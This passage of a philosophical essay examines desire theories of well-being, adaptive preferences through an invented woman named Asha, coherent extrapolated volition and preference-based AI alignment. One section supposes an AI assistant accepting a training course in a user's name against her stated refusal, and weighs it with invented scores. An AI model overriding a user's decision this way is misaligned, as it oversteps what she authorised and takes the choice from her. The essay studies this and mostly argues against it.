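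To avoid the conclusion that the machine makes its user better off, Forrester could give unfitting wants a weight of zero or less, or limit how much good a person can get from events that have little to do with her. Either change would help, but each needs a defence besides giving the right answer about the machine. Without such a change, the weighted sum can fall only because lethargy makes the user lose things she had before.

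The proposal also means that a person's own wants no longer settle what is good for her. Forrester accepts this but tries to soften it by letting what is fitting vary between individuals. It is fitting for a dog to want dog food, for example, but not for its owner. This makes the standard less alien to the person, but leaves open which facts about her should count. If her upbringing counts, wanting little might be fitting for a woman who has been taught to expect little. If it doesn't, someone has to judge what is desirable for her independently of what she has come to care about, which desire theorists hoped to avoid.

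### Accepting that the machine is good for its user

Some hedonists accept that life in the experience machine would be good and try to explain away the intuition against it. A desire theorist can respond to the desire machine in the same way, and much of Heathwood's work suggests this response. When critics object to desires that seem pointless or base, Heathwood replies that satisfying them still benefits people, and that we can still criticise such desires on moral or aesthetic grounds. Dietz (2023) reports in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* that Heathwood also thinks desires created by other people shouldn't trouble us on reflection. His example is an infomercial that makes someone want a vacuum-powered haircutting device.

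This reply is stronger than it may seem. The Stoic Epictetus advised his students to wish for things to happen as they do, and many people have found that good advice. If a Stoic's serenity is good for him, a desire theorist may ask why the same serenity should be worthless when it comes from surgery. One answer is that the Stoic still looks after his children and does his job, while the machine's user does nothing. But a defender of the machine could say that we are then reacting to the user's idleness and not to her contentment.

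Heathwood does restrict which desires count, though the restriction doesn't exclude the machine's. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and counts only desires that involve genuine attraction. Heathwood intends this to solve a case from Derek Parfit, in which someone injects you with an addictive drug. You wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and you always have one available. The drug gives you no pleasure, and you would suffer only if you went without it. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the addiction improves your life. Heathwood can deny this, because the addict feels driven to take the drug but doesn't find it appealing.

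The machine's user is almost the reverse of the addict. She finds everything appealing but doesn't feel driven to do anything. Her attraction seems as genuine as anyone's, so on Heathwood's theory her wants count. Heathwood has also defended counting only wants that the person is aware of having satisfied. That restriction would exclude her wants about the number of fish in the Amazon, but not those about her job, her home or anything she reads in the newspaper.

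Heathwood himself identifies a problem with accepting the verdict. If satisfying a pointless or base desire benefits a person, those who accept the verdict may have to deny that benefiting someone always gives us a reason to act. Otherwise we have a reason to put people through the machine, and the more frustrated they are, the stronger that reason is. But Heathwood relies on the idea that welfare provides reasons when he discusses another case, a man with a compulsion to turn on radios. Dropping that idea would make the machine less alarming, but it would also make it less clear why it matters whether a life goes well.

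### Giving priority to the wants people already have

Other desire theorists deny that creating a satisfied want benefits anyone. Dietz traces this view to the political theorist Brian Barry, who was answering Rawls's objection that if satisfaction is all that matters, people should be ready to abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promise more of it. Barry replied that what is good is satisfying the wants a person actually has. One can favor satisfying people's desires and still be "neutral about making satisfied desires". Dietz calls this view "reactive" and the opposing view, that acquiring new satisfied desires is itself a benefit, "proactive".

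A case from the philosopher Richard Arneson shows the appeal of the reactive view. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and keen on philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would replace all these desires with others. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, gives a version in which he would leave Sam and happily spend his days reading about science. He is already very well off, but the pill would give him even more satisfaction over his lifetime. The essay argues that if he prefers to honor his present attachments, taking the pill would be worse for him. If he refuses it, he never has the desires that would have favored taking it, so refusing neglects nothing he will ever care about.

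The essay also quotes Dorsey's later case of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She would pass the last tests if she took them, but she could instead take a pill that would make her content to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks she owes it to herself to become an astronaut. Unlike the trumpeter, who gives up something he could never have, Faith would be giving up something within her reach. The reactive view can explain this difference, because her existing want gives her a reason to take the tests, while his gives him nothing useful to do.

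Dietz finds several problems with the view that gaining and satisfying new desires doesn't benefit us. Introducing a friend to a hobby that she will come to love seems to benefit her, even if it satisfies none of her existing desires. A newborn baby has no desires about the distant future, and a carefree teenager may have none either, but each would lose a great deal by dying. On this view, it is hard to say what they would lose.

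The view also has trouble with wants that someone has already created. Dietz imagines a woman hypnotized into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, giving her the book now surely would. A friend who knew the hypnosis was coming and couldn't prevent it would also do her good by ordering the book in advance. A desire theorist therefore can't simply ignore created wants. Ignoring all future wants would be no better, since a young man would then have no reason to save for an old age he doesn't yet care about.

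Dietz considers a version that avoids some of these results by making the benefit relative to whoever is judging it. The woman's new want doesn't count for the hypnotist while he is deciding whether to create it, but it counts for her friend, and for the hypnotist afterwards. This version gives sensible advice in each case. But it implies that how well her life goes depends on who is judging and when, and that the hypnotist can later regard what he did as a benefit to her.

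The desire machine raises a similar difficulty. A woman's existing attachments may be a good reason for her to stay out of it. Once she has been through it, though, her actual wants are the ones it gave her, and the world satisfies all of them. Without some addition, the theory implies that she is now doing very well. It explains why she should refuse the machine better than it explains why we pity her afterwards.

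The reactive view is also less help to people who never had larger wants to protect. A child put through the machine at birth would have no earlier attachments for it to violate. And on this view, the government programme in Andhra Pradesh would not have benefited women merely by leading them to want clean water. The view can still count the water itself as a benefit, either because the women wanted it by the time it came or because it served older wants, such as keeping their children healthy. But it gives priority to whatever a person happens to want, including wants that deprivation has already shrunk.

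The online essay considers a compromise that counts both existing attachments and total satisfaction, so a pill would be worth taking only if it offered a large gain. In the essay's view, this still imposes too much on people. The compromise also wouldn't reliably rule out the desire machine, which offers as large a gain in satisfaction as anything could.

### Counting only frustration

The philosopher Christoph Fehige takes a more radical position, antifrustrationism, which holds that a frustrated desire is bad for a person but a satisfied one is no better than never having had the desire. He asks us to suppose that someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. It is hard to believe that this does Kate a favor. Peter Singer compares creating a desire to entering a debit in a ledger, which satisfying the desire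 merely cancels. On this model, the hypnotised woman gains nothing from being made to want the book and then getting it, but once she wants it, giving it to her does help her.

Dietz points out that antifrustrationism is pessimistic, since it implies that a life in which every desire was satisfied would be no better for the person than never having been born, and that a life with a single frustrated desire would be worse. Fehige accepts these implications, but few desire theorists would want to. Dietz also thinks that antifrustrationism abandons the spirit of the reactive view, because it treats frustration as an evil to minimise, whatever the person cares about.

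Antifrustrationism is also a weak defence against the desire machine. On this view, the thousands of new satisfied wants do the user no good, but the machine also removes her frustrated wants. In the table of invented cases, the trumpeter who keeps longing has one frustrated want, while the trombonist and the machine's user have none. If only frustration counts, the trombonist and the machine's user are equally well off, and both are better off than the trumpeter. Someone with many frustrated wants would, on this view, have a strong reason to enter the machine.

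Fehige's supporters could say that an unsatisfied desire still counts against a life after it is erased, and that only getting the thing wanted can change this. The machine would then leave its user's old frustrations in place, but so would every other way of giving up a desire. The trombonist's failure on the trumpet would count against his life for good, and so would the dreams that most people have at five and never think about again.

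## Acting on what people would want if better informed

A theory that counts actual wants implies that the desire machine is good for its user. The standard fix is to count the wants a person would have if better informed. A thirsty woman may want to drink from a well because she doesn't know that a dead animal has fouled it. She would lose that want if she knew, so the revised theory can count the drink as bad for her, based on her own concern for her health. Loeb (1995) describes theories of this kind as "enormously popular".

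Adaptive preferences are a harder test, because a person can be well informed and still want very little. Asha, a hypothetical woman, was raised by parents who fed her brothers first and taught her that a girl's concerns come after everyone else's. At thirty, she keeps the accounts for her brother's shop without pay. When an aunt offers to send her on a teacher-training course, Asha refuses because her brother would have to hire a bookkeeper and because she wrongly thinks she would do badly. On the repaired theory, whether the course would be good for her depends on whether she would still refuse it if she were better informed.

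### Three ways of correcting a want

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, defended a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants are the ultimate criterion of what is good for her. But he thought it absurd that we should be as obliged to satisfy people's unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. He therefore distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

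Knowing the facts would correct Asha's mistake about her abilities. It wouldn't obviously change how much she thinks she matters, since she can reason without error from the premise that her brother's convenience is more important than her career. The condition about her state of mind might help if low self-regard makes people less rational, but Harsanyi's example is a strong emotion that hinders choice at the moment, and Asha is calm. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, when adding up what people want. Neither Asha's deference nor her brother's wish for an unpaid bookkeeper is antisocial in this sense.

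Harsanyi thought that something a person wants can be bad for her only if it conflicts with her own preferences "at some deeper level". This fits the thirsty woman, who cares more about her health than about this particular drink. But if Asha's upbringing shaped her thoroughly enough, she may have no deeper preference that conflicts with what she wants.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a treatment he called "cognitive psychotherapy". As Loeb explains, Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive as much criticism and correction by facts and logic as possible. Rosati (1995) notes that he required only the information available to people. Asha might dwell on having done better at school than her brothers, or on how easily her brother can afford a bookkeeper. Her deference might then weaken, as a fear of dogs can weaken in someone who spends time with gentle ones. But childhood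 lessons can be hard to unlearn. If her deference didn't weaken, Brandt's test would count it as rational just because it was so deeply ingrained.

The philosopher Peter Railton replaced the treatment with an adviser. On his account, what is good for Asha is what a fully and vividly informed version of her would want her actual self to want. This improves on asking what Asha would want if she knew everything, because she would then have no use for a training course, but she could still want the real Asha to take one. Railton's adviser also makes no errors of reasoning and always chooses the best means to her ends. But Railton doesn't require her ends to differ from Asha's, so she may advise Asha to go on putting her brother first.

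A simple model shows what each correction changes. Suppose Asha accepts an offer only if

*w* × *g* > *c*,

where *g* is what she expects to gain, *c* is what it would cost her brother, and *w* is how much she counts her own good relative to his. If she thought of herself as his equal, *w* would be 1. In the invented figures below, the course would really be worth 10 to her and would cost him 3.

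| Whose wants decide | *w* | Expected gain | Weighted gain | Takes the course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha as she is | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | No |
| Asha with Harsanyi's true preferences, if her self-regard stays the same | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | No |
| Asha after Brandt's treatment, if her deference partly fades | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Asha after Brandt's treatment, if it doesn't fade | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | No |
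| Railton's adviser, if she shares Asha's self-regard | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | No |
| Asha if she appreciated her equal worth | 1 | 10 | 10 | Yes |

Better information raises the gain she expects from 4 to 10, but she still refuses unless something also raises *w*.

### Knowing everything except one's own worth

Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, argues that the usual informed desire tests rule out ignorance and psychosis but let through what she calls deformed desires, such as women's "slavish" desires. She adds a requirement inspired by Kant, under which a desire fails the test if it would be irrational for someone who appreciates her equal worth to adopt it.

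One reply is that Asha does lack information. Women don't matter less than men, so a fully informed Asha wouldn't believe that they do. This reply works if there are moral facts and the adviser knows them. But Harsanyi asked only for factual information, because he wanted a person's own preferences to settle what is good for her. If the adviser also knows how much people matter, she may know which lives are worth wanting too. A theory that lets her use this knowledge is close to an objective-list theory.

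Another reply is that learning the facts can change more than the table allows. People who tell a girl that she matters less usually also tell her other things, for example that girls can't do mathematics or that educated women neglect their children. If Asha's low opinion of herself depends on such claims, correcting them may raise *w*. The rapid fall in the share of Nigerian women who accept wife-beating suggests that attitudes of this kind can change quickly. But this is a prediction about psychology, and it will be true of only some women. An informed-desire theorist would have to say that a woman who remained deferential after learning all the facts loses nothing by deferring.

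The best reply separates what Asha wants for herself from what she wants overall. Her brother's costs are a reason for her to refuse the course, but they don't make it less good for her. If we ask only what she would want for her own sake, we can leave out *w* and *c*, and she would want the course because she would gain 10 from it. A desire theorist can then say that Asha sacrifices her own good by refusing, whether or not she is right to refuse.

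This works well for the invented figures, but it assumes that her parents' lessons changed only how she weighs herself against other people, when they may also have changed what she wants for herself. If she has come to want, for her own sake, to be a dutiful sister, and has no interest in teaching even when she knows what it is like, then on a desire theory there is no gain of 10. Superson's argument is strongest against this version of the case.

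Superson's requirement also has a drawback, because it holds Asha's wants to a standard that she doesn't accept. It doesn't require women to be ambitious, since an Asha with *w* = 1 would still refuse a course worth only 2 to her. Serene Khader's test uses flourishing for a similar purpose. A desire theorist who adopts either standard no longer treats a person's own concerns as decisive. Without one, the theorist has to accept some conclusions that the repair was supposed to avoid.

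Some desire theorists would rather not appeal to what people would want if better informed. Murphy (1999) sets out a "simple" theory on which only actual desires count, and they count just as much even if the person would lack them in some hypothetical situation. This avoids having to choose an idealisation. It also implies that Asha is better off without the course if she doesn't want it now, even if her only reason is a mistaken belief about her abilities.

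### Could one mind compare every life it might lead?

Superson worries that full information might change Asha too little, while Rosati worries that it might change her too much. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's paper, Rosati thinks that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and that her adviser's wishes may not. Suppose someone freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to fully grasp how much this hurts them, and so wants her to stop. But if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what this more sensitive person wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because a chocolate-loving version of her would want it.

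Asha could say the same about an adviser who prized independence. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted for them. Many people defer to a version of themselves who knows more, as when someone asks what she will think of a tattoo in twenty years. Rosati objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu offers a different reply in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, which would count those ideals among her motives. If Asha has always admired her old schoolteacher, then an adviser who tells her to train as a teacher is appealing to something she already cares about. This reply doesn't help a woman whose ideals have shrunk along with her other wants.

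Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist. It is easy to imagine choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, because eating either one doesn't change your tastes. But a person has to be sensitive to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and insensitive to appreciate a life of stubborn insensitivity. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between them that she would have no stable character on which to base a preference.

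Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* raises related doubts. One difficulty is that a person's limits help shape what she can value. An example is the orphan monk who has never considered another life. An adviser who had worked as a gardener for ten years before entering the monastery would learn what it is like to be a monk who used to garden, not what the monk's own life is like. She could erase her memory of gardening first, but then she couldn't compare the two lives. If she read a report of each life instead, she would have to judge them by whatever tastes she happened to have.

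Norlin replies that these arguments defeat only theories that require the adviser to know everything about her options. A theorist could require the adviser to know only as much as the person herself is capable of knowing, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept this. Brandt similarly requires only available information. But this restriction is a problem in cases of deprivation. If no woman in Asha's district has ever trained as a teacher, little of what Asha most needs to know is available there. Correcting her preferences with only that information would leave more of her upbringing's influence in place than correcting them with full information.

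Another way to avoid relying on a single all-knowing mind is to use several with limited knowledge. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay, proposes simulating several versions of a person, who start from different ages and develop along different paths. These versions would then vote and trade with one another in a kind of parliament. The gardener and the monk could each have a seat, so neither would need to understand the other's life completely.

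In Asha's case, the result could depend on how the seats are shared out. If seven of the ten versions of her start from age thirty, a deferential majority may turn down the course. If seven start from age three and grow up in households that treat girls and boys alike, the majority may accept it. Someone has to decide which starting points count, and that is close to deciding which upbringing produces a woman's real wants.

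### Coherent extrapolated volition

Philosophers could leave such problems open, but people who thought about building extremely capable AI wanted to know what it should aim at. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, answered with an informed-desire theory for all of humanity at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it would be a mistake for a superintelligent system to act on people's current wishes, which are often confused or ignorant. It should act on what they would wish after a process of improvement. Read as an algorithm, the proposal has roughly these steps:

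1. Take people as they are, with their present beliefs and wants and their wishes about what kind of people to be.
2. Work out what they would want if they knew more.
3. Work out what they would want if they also thought faster, so that they could follow an argument further.
4. Move each person closer to the person she wishes she were.
5. Work out how these people's wants would develop if they "had grown up farther together".
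6. Compare the results. Act on the wishes that converge, and not on those that diverge or conflict.

Yudkowsky also wanted people's extrapolated wishes to govern the procedure itself, including how the system extrapolates and how it interprets what it finds.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates the last of the six steps. After extrapolation, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The system would prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave pizza toppings alone. According to Arbital, nobody should attempt this with the first advanced AI they build because the target is so complicated, but it might suit a second one, built after a simpler system that only carries out limited tasks.

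Moving people towards who they wish they were could make Asha's position worse. Her parents taught her to admire selflessness, so she may wish she minded her tired eyes and unpaid evenings less. An extrapolation that followed this wish would produce a more obedient Asha. Growing up farther together is the part of the proposal most likely to supply what Superson thinks is missing, since a woman can learn her own worth from people who treat her as an equal. But Asha could also learn from them that she is worth less, and which lesson she learns may depend on how much the brothers change in the meantime.

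The rule about divergence matters just as much. A utilitarian would let large gains to some people outweigh losses to others. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a theorem of Harsanyi's that researchers use to justify this. If everyone's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility for an outcome *x* has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

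*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*).

Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person she would turn out to be should give each the same probability.

Suppose a village considers a rule that lets daughters refuse an arranged match. After extrapolation, the rule is worth 9 to Asha's daughter, 4 to Asha and −5 to her brother. With equal weights, the sum is 8, so a utilitarian system would introduce the rule. Their wishes don't converge, so Yudkowsky's system would apparently do nothing. That protects people from a system that imposes one group's ideals on another, but it also leaves in place a custom that suits the brother. Both systems would provide a clean well, which would be worth something to all three.

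It isn't clear how often people's extrapolated wishes would converge. *CEV: Coherence versus Extrapolation*, an online discussion, argues that people differ much more in their distant ideals than in their everyday choices. Extrapolation relies heavily on those ideals, so the further it goes, the harder agreement becomes. One suggestion in the discussion is to find what people agree on first and extrapolate afterwards. But the agreement would then rest on the uncorrected wants of people like Asha, and her village might agree that her place is in the shop.

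*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises a problem similar to Rosati's. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. The computer scientist's knowledge gave him wants that would mean nothing to the hunter-gatherer. If extrapolation changes people this much, they may not recognise the result as what they wanted.

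A defender can reply that Yudkowsky wasn't trying to define what is good for anyone. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argues that ideal-adviser theories try to say what the good is, whereas coherent extrapolated volition only has to approximate it well. An approximation can be good enough even if it gets a few strange cases wrong. But it should not make the same mistake about millions of people with similar upbringings, which could happen if their deference remains after extrapolation.

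### What AI designers took from the debate

Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, has had more modest aims. By 2020, one popular idea was to have a system observe what people do, infer what they prefer and help them get it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gave three reasons against following such "revealed preferences". People sometimes prefer things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances. On the third point, Gabriel cited Sen on people who become reconciled to deprivation, and warned that an AI system could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination". For example, a system that watched Asha's family at dinner would infer that she likes to eat last.

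Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, thought informed preferences were an incomplete remedy. They correct errors of fact and reasoning, but someone must choose a filter through which to view people's behaviour. They also don't correct a person's ends, since, as Hume held, full information and good reasoning are compatible with any end, including self-harm. Gabriel viewed people's objective interests more favourably, such as health, education and a sense of self-worth. This list would cover much of what Asha lacks. But he thought interests were also an incomplete guide, because stealing may be in my interest even if I have no right to steal. He concluded that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse.

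Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and deny that preferences are basic. They hold that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. Asha may value loyalty, learning and her family's good opinion, and form a preference about the course only when her aunt's letter arrives. An assistant that recorded only her refusal would miss the values and reasons behind it. It would also treat the refusal as fixed, although she might answer differently in another year or in other company.

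Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences help when someone changes her mind because she has learned something. But if her wants adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the later wants are no better informed than the earlier ones, so an assistant can't decide which to serve by asking which are better informed. A system that tries to satisfy her current wants may also change them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning a general-purpose AI system with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant is unsure what a person wants and doesn't assume that her choices in one setting carry over to another. It makes sure she is well informed but leaves hard choices to her, and it lets her values grow without manipulating or restricting them.

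They argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate more highly. The raters are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, a standard set by their instructions, rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

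This moves the problem to the raters and the people who write their instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters don't notice some form of discrimination, the model won't learn to detect it either. They suggest giving more say to the people a harm affects most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about it. That is often good advice, but not when those people have adapted to the harm. If a developer asked women brought up like Asha to judge whether an answer demeans women, some of them might see nothing wrong.

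*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose contributors include staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that safety is only half of what alignment should achieve, and that AI systems should also help people flourish. It objects to training on preferences partly because people often prefer things that don't make them better off. Users may prefer flattery to truth, a quick answer to understanding, or an engaging conversation to an insight. A user who enjoys flattery can usually say, when asked, that she would rather hear the truth, so an assistant can act on that want instead. Asha's case is different because she may have no conflicting want for an assistant to appeal to.

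Laukkonen and colleagues also reject the assumption that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. They would rather have many communities set their own aims. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help her act in line with her higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets or enforces the goals. They compare a good system to a doctor or lawyer who uses their knowledge to help a client but leaves the final decision to the client. A user could also choose a system that simply follows instructions.

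Consent works well for a man who asks his assistant to stop him from gambling. It is less reassuring if Asha asks hers to make her a more patient and obedient sister. That is her higher goal, and nobody has used the system to impose it on her, but an assistant that helps her reach it will entrench the want that seemed suspect.

Developers now write down much of how their models should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues describe detailed behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's, which work as a kind of contract between developers, users and regulators. They also describe how Anthropic trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers using a written list of principles, known as a constitution. They say such documents could encode virtues as well as prohibitions, but have so far leaned towards safety. A prohibition on harmful answers would do little for Asha, because a polite letter refusing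 a training course is not dangerous.

### Obeying, overriding and asking

Suppose Asha tells an AI assistant to write that letter. The assistant could write it at once, or it could accept the course in her name. It could also first tell her that her school marks are well above the entry standard and that her brother could hire a part-time bookkeeper cheaply, then write whatever she decides. The invented scores below rate how well each response would serve her, out of ten.

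| Response | She has thought it through | She refuses because she thinks she matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the refusal | 10 | 2 |
| Gives her the facts, then does as she says | 9 | 5 |
| Accepts the course in her name | 1 | 6 |

If *p* is the probability that she refuses because she thinks she matters less, the expected scores are 10 − 8*p* for obeying at once, 9 − 4*p* for giving her the facts and 1 + 5*p* for overriding her. Giving her the facts is best when *p* is between 25% and about 89%. Overriding her is best only when the assistant is nearly certain that her upbringing explains the refusal. The assistant is unlikely to be that certain, because it sees only a few of her messages and knows little about her childhood.

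A strict desire theorist will object to the last column, which assumes that refusing is bad for Asha even if the course would satisfy none of her wants, informed or otherwise. The objection is fair, but people who disagree about what is good for Asha can still agree on much of what her assistant should do. Someone who rejects the column should write the letter or give her the facts, which would take only a minute of her time. Someone who accepts it should still usually prefer giving her the facts to overriding her.

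Overriding people also becomes more dangerous as a system gains users. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use AI systems each month, so a developer with a mistaken idea of flourishing could spoil the plans of a great many people, whereas a mistaken aunt might spoil only her niece's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a single system built to satisfy humanity's combined preferences would concentrate enormous power, and that its creators' values would probably prevail. Such errors would matter most if people could no longer reverse them.

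Simple obedience can also do harm more gradually. Suppose Asha's assistant learns from each refusal and stops showing her courses, then jobs, then news about women who study or work. After a few years, she rarely refuses anything, and the assistant's record of her preferences looks more accurate than ever. But the assistant has removed the examples that might have taught her to want more. The girl in Epictetus's example who saw only one way to be valued was in a similar position, though nobody had used her own past choices to select what she saw.

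An assistant can reduce this danger without deciding what Asha ought to want. It can keep showing her some options she has never tried, and treat her silence about a career as weak evidence that she doesn't want one. If she asks for help becoming more patient with her brother, it can give that help and also ask what she would tell her daughter to do in her place. If she says her daughter should take the course, the assistant can point out that she already has a standard that would favor a different life for herself. If she says her daughter should refuse as well, the assistant can introduce her to a woman from a similar family who became a teacher, and still send the letter if she wants it sent.

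## A future in which everyone gets what they want

Asha turned down the training course partly because her brother would have had to pay a bookkeeper. In a rich enough society, an AI system could keep his accounts for almost nothing, and she could become a teacher, stay in the shop or do neither. Some people expect AI to make the whole world that rich.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future in which everyone gets what they want, called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science keeps advancing, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

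Moorhouse and MacAskill call the view that a future in which everyone gets what they want is at least mostly great "easygoing liberalism". An easygoing liberal cares that people get to live the lives they want and isn't fussy about which lives those are. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the view appealing but reject it.

The description leaves open what the hundred billion people want and how they came to want it. A woman who never imagined she could study might live happily in this future, minding a shop that could now run without her.

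### Measuring a future by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare every future with the best feasible one, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well. They call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the best feasible future's value, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50%.

They give these percentages a meaning by comparing a guaranteed future with a gamble. Let the best feasible future have a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. The value of a future *F* is then the probability *p* that makes the following true:

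*F* for certain is exactly as good as a chance *p* of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − *p* of extinction.

If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, having it for certain is as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. Someone can accept this as a judgement about value and still think it would be wrong to gamble with everyone's lives.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the measure with three moral views, which differ on whether there is a limit to how good or bad the world can be.

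| Moral view | Value of common-sense utopia |
|---|---|
| No limit in either direction | 0.0001 |
| A limit to how good the world can be and to how bad | 0.8 |
| A limit only to how good it can be | 0.8 |

Someone who finds all three equally plausible could take the average, (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53. A guaranteed common-sense utopia would then be about as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future (Moorhouse and MacAskill give 54%), so it would only just count as mostly great. They warn that other ways of combining moral views can give very different results.

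Common-sense utopia scores so low on the first view because twice as many good lives are always twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, while common-sense utopia stays within one solar system. This shortfall has nothing to do with adaptation, and neither do most of their other worries, such as that future people might mistreat digital beings or ban the most valuable goods. Someone who thinks shrunken wants would spoil this utopia therefore needs a separate argument.

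### Forecasts of abundance

The forecasts mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do much of the intellectual work people are paid for. The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who spoke of "radical abundance" in 2025, and Elon Musk, who predicted in 2023 that everyone would have whatever goods and services they want. Both men run companies that develop AI. Stevenson says economists tend to be more sceptical about such rapid growth, though most think a new era of rapid development is possible.

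Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that after AGI, the people who decide how society goes will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. The forecast covers only those decision-makers, who may not be typical. Ruan (2026) is more cautious. She thinks AGI could make reasoning, design and scientific research far more plentiful, but she doesn't predict when, and she expects land, energy, human attention, care and social status to stay scarce.

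Even if the forecasts are right, abundance may reach most people late. Stevenson points out that between 1760 and 1840, in the early Industrial Revolution, output per head grew while workers' real wages barely rose, if at all. Many people worked their whole lives without gaining from the new machines. A similar delay after AGI would matter a great deal if societies made their most lasting decisions while most people were still poor.

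### The optimistic argument and the objection to it

An easygoing liberal could argue as follows:

1. AI will make goods and services so plentiful that people can have nearly everything they want for themselves.
2. People will be free to pursue those wants as long as they don't harm others.
3. A future in which people freely get what they want for themselves is at least mostly great.
4. So if humanity survives and the forecasts are right, the future will be at least mostly great.

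A critic who worries about adaptive preferences can grant the abundance and the freedom and still deny that getting what people want is enough. To succeed, she has to establish three claims:

- Many of the wants people have today are shrunken.
- These wants would stay shrunken under abundance.
- The resulting loss would be large compared with the value of the best feasible future.

If people's wants haven't shrunk, abundance has no shrunken wants to preserve. If they have shrunk but would soon recover, the loss is brief compared with a future that may last millions of years. And if wanting little makes people only slightly worse off, the future could still be mostly great.

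### How many present wants have shrunk?

Surveys of poor people give the critic limited support, since parents in Doba had high hopes for their children and poor Germans stayed dissatisfied. Custom does seem to lower some hopes, such as mothers' plans for their daughters. So the critic can fairly say that many people have some wants that their circumstances have reduced, but not that the poor in general want only what they have.

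It might be better to compare people's present wants with what abundance would make possible. A rich lawyer doesn't plan to spend fifty years learning the cello and another fifty studying whales, because she expects to be dead by then. If AI greatly extended human life, her plans would turn out to have been adaptive, since she limited them partly because a longer life was out of reach. Almost everyone's wants are limited in this way.

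Moorhouse and MacAskill think people exaggerate the value of goods that are just about attainable. Someone may feel that one promotion would make her life nearly perfect, then get it and see how much is still missing. A future may seem near-best to us for the same reason. If they are right, common-sense utopia may be an adaptive ideal, one that appeals to people who have known only short lives, tiring work and war.

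But this broader comparison makes it harder for the critic to argue that wants would stay small. The lawyer's plans are modest only because nobody has offered her another century of life. If a doctor did, she would probably start thinking about learning the cello. The small wants most likely to persist when people can have much more are those with some other source, as Asha's come from her belief that she matters less than her brother. Fewer people have wants like that.

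### Would abundance enlarge them?

We have good reason to expect people's wants to grow. Abundance would remove the scarcity that shaped many of them, and Harriet Baber's account of Jayamma and Vasanti implies that people take better options when they get them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people who reach a pleasant future to get used to it and find room for improvement. Stevenson reports that life satisfaction keeps rising with income, with no clear point at which more money stops helping. The increase follows the logarithm of income, so doubling from $1,000 to $2,000 goes with about the same gain as doubling from $50,000 to $100,000. This suggests that people in rich countries haven't run out of uses for money, though a millionfold increase would be about twenty doublings, far beyond the range of the data.

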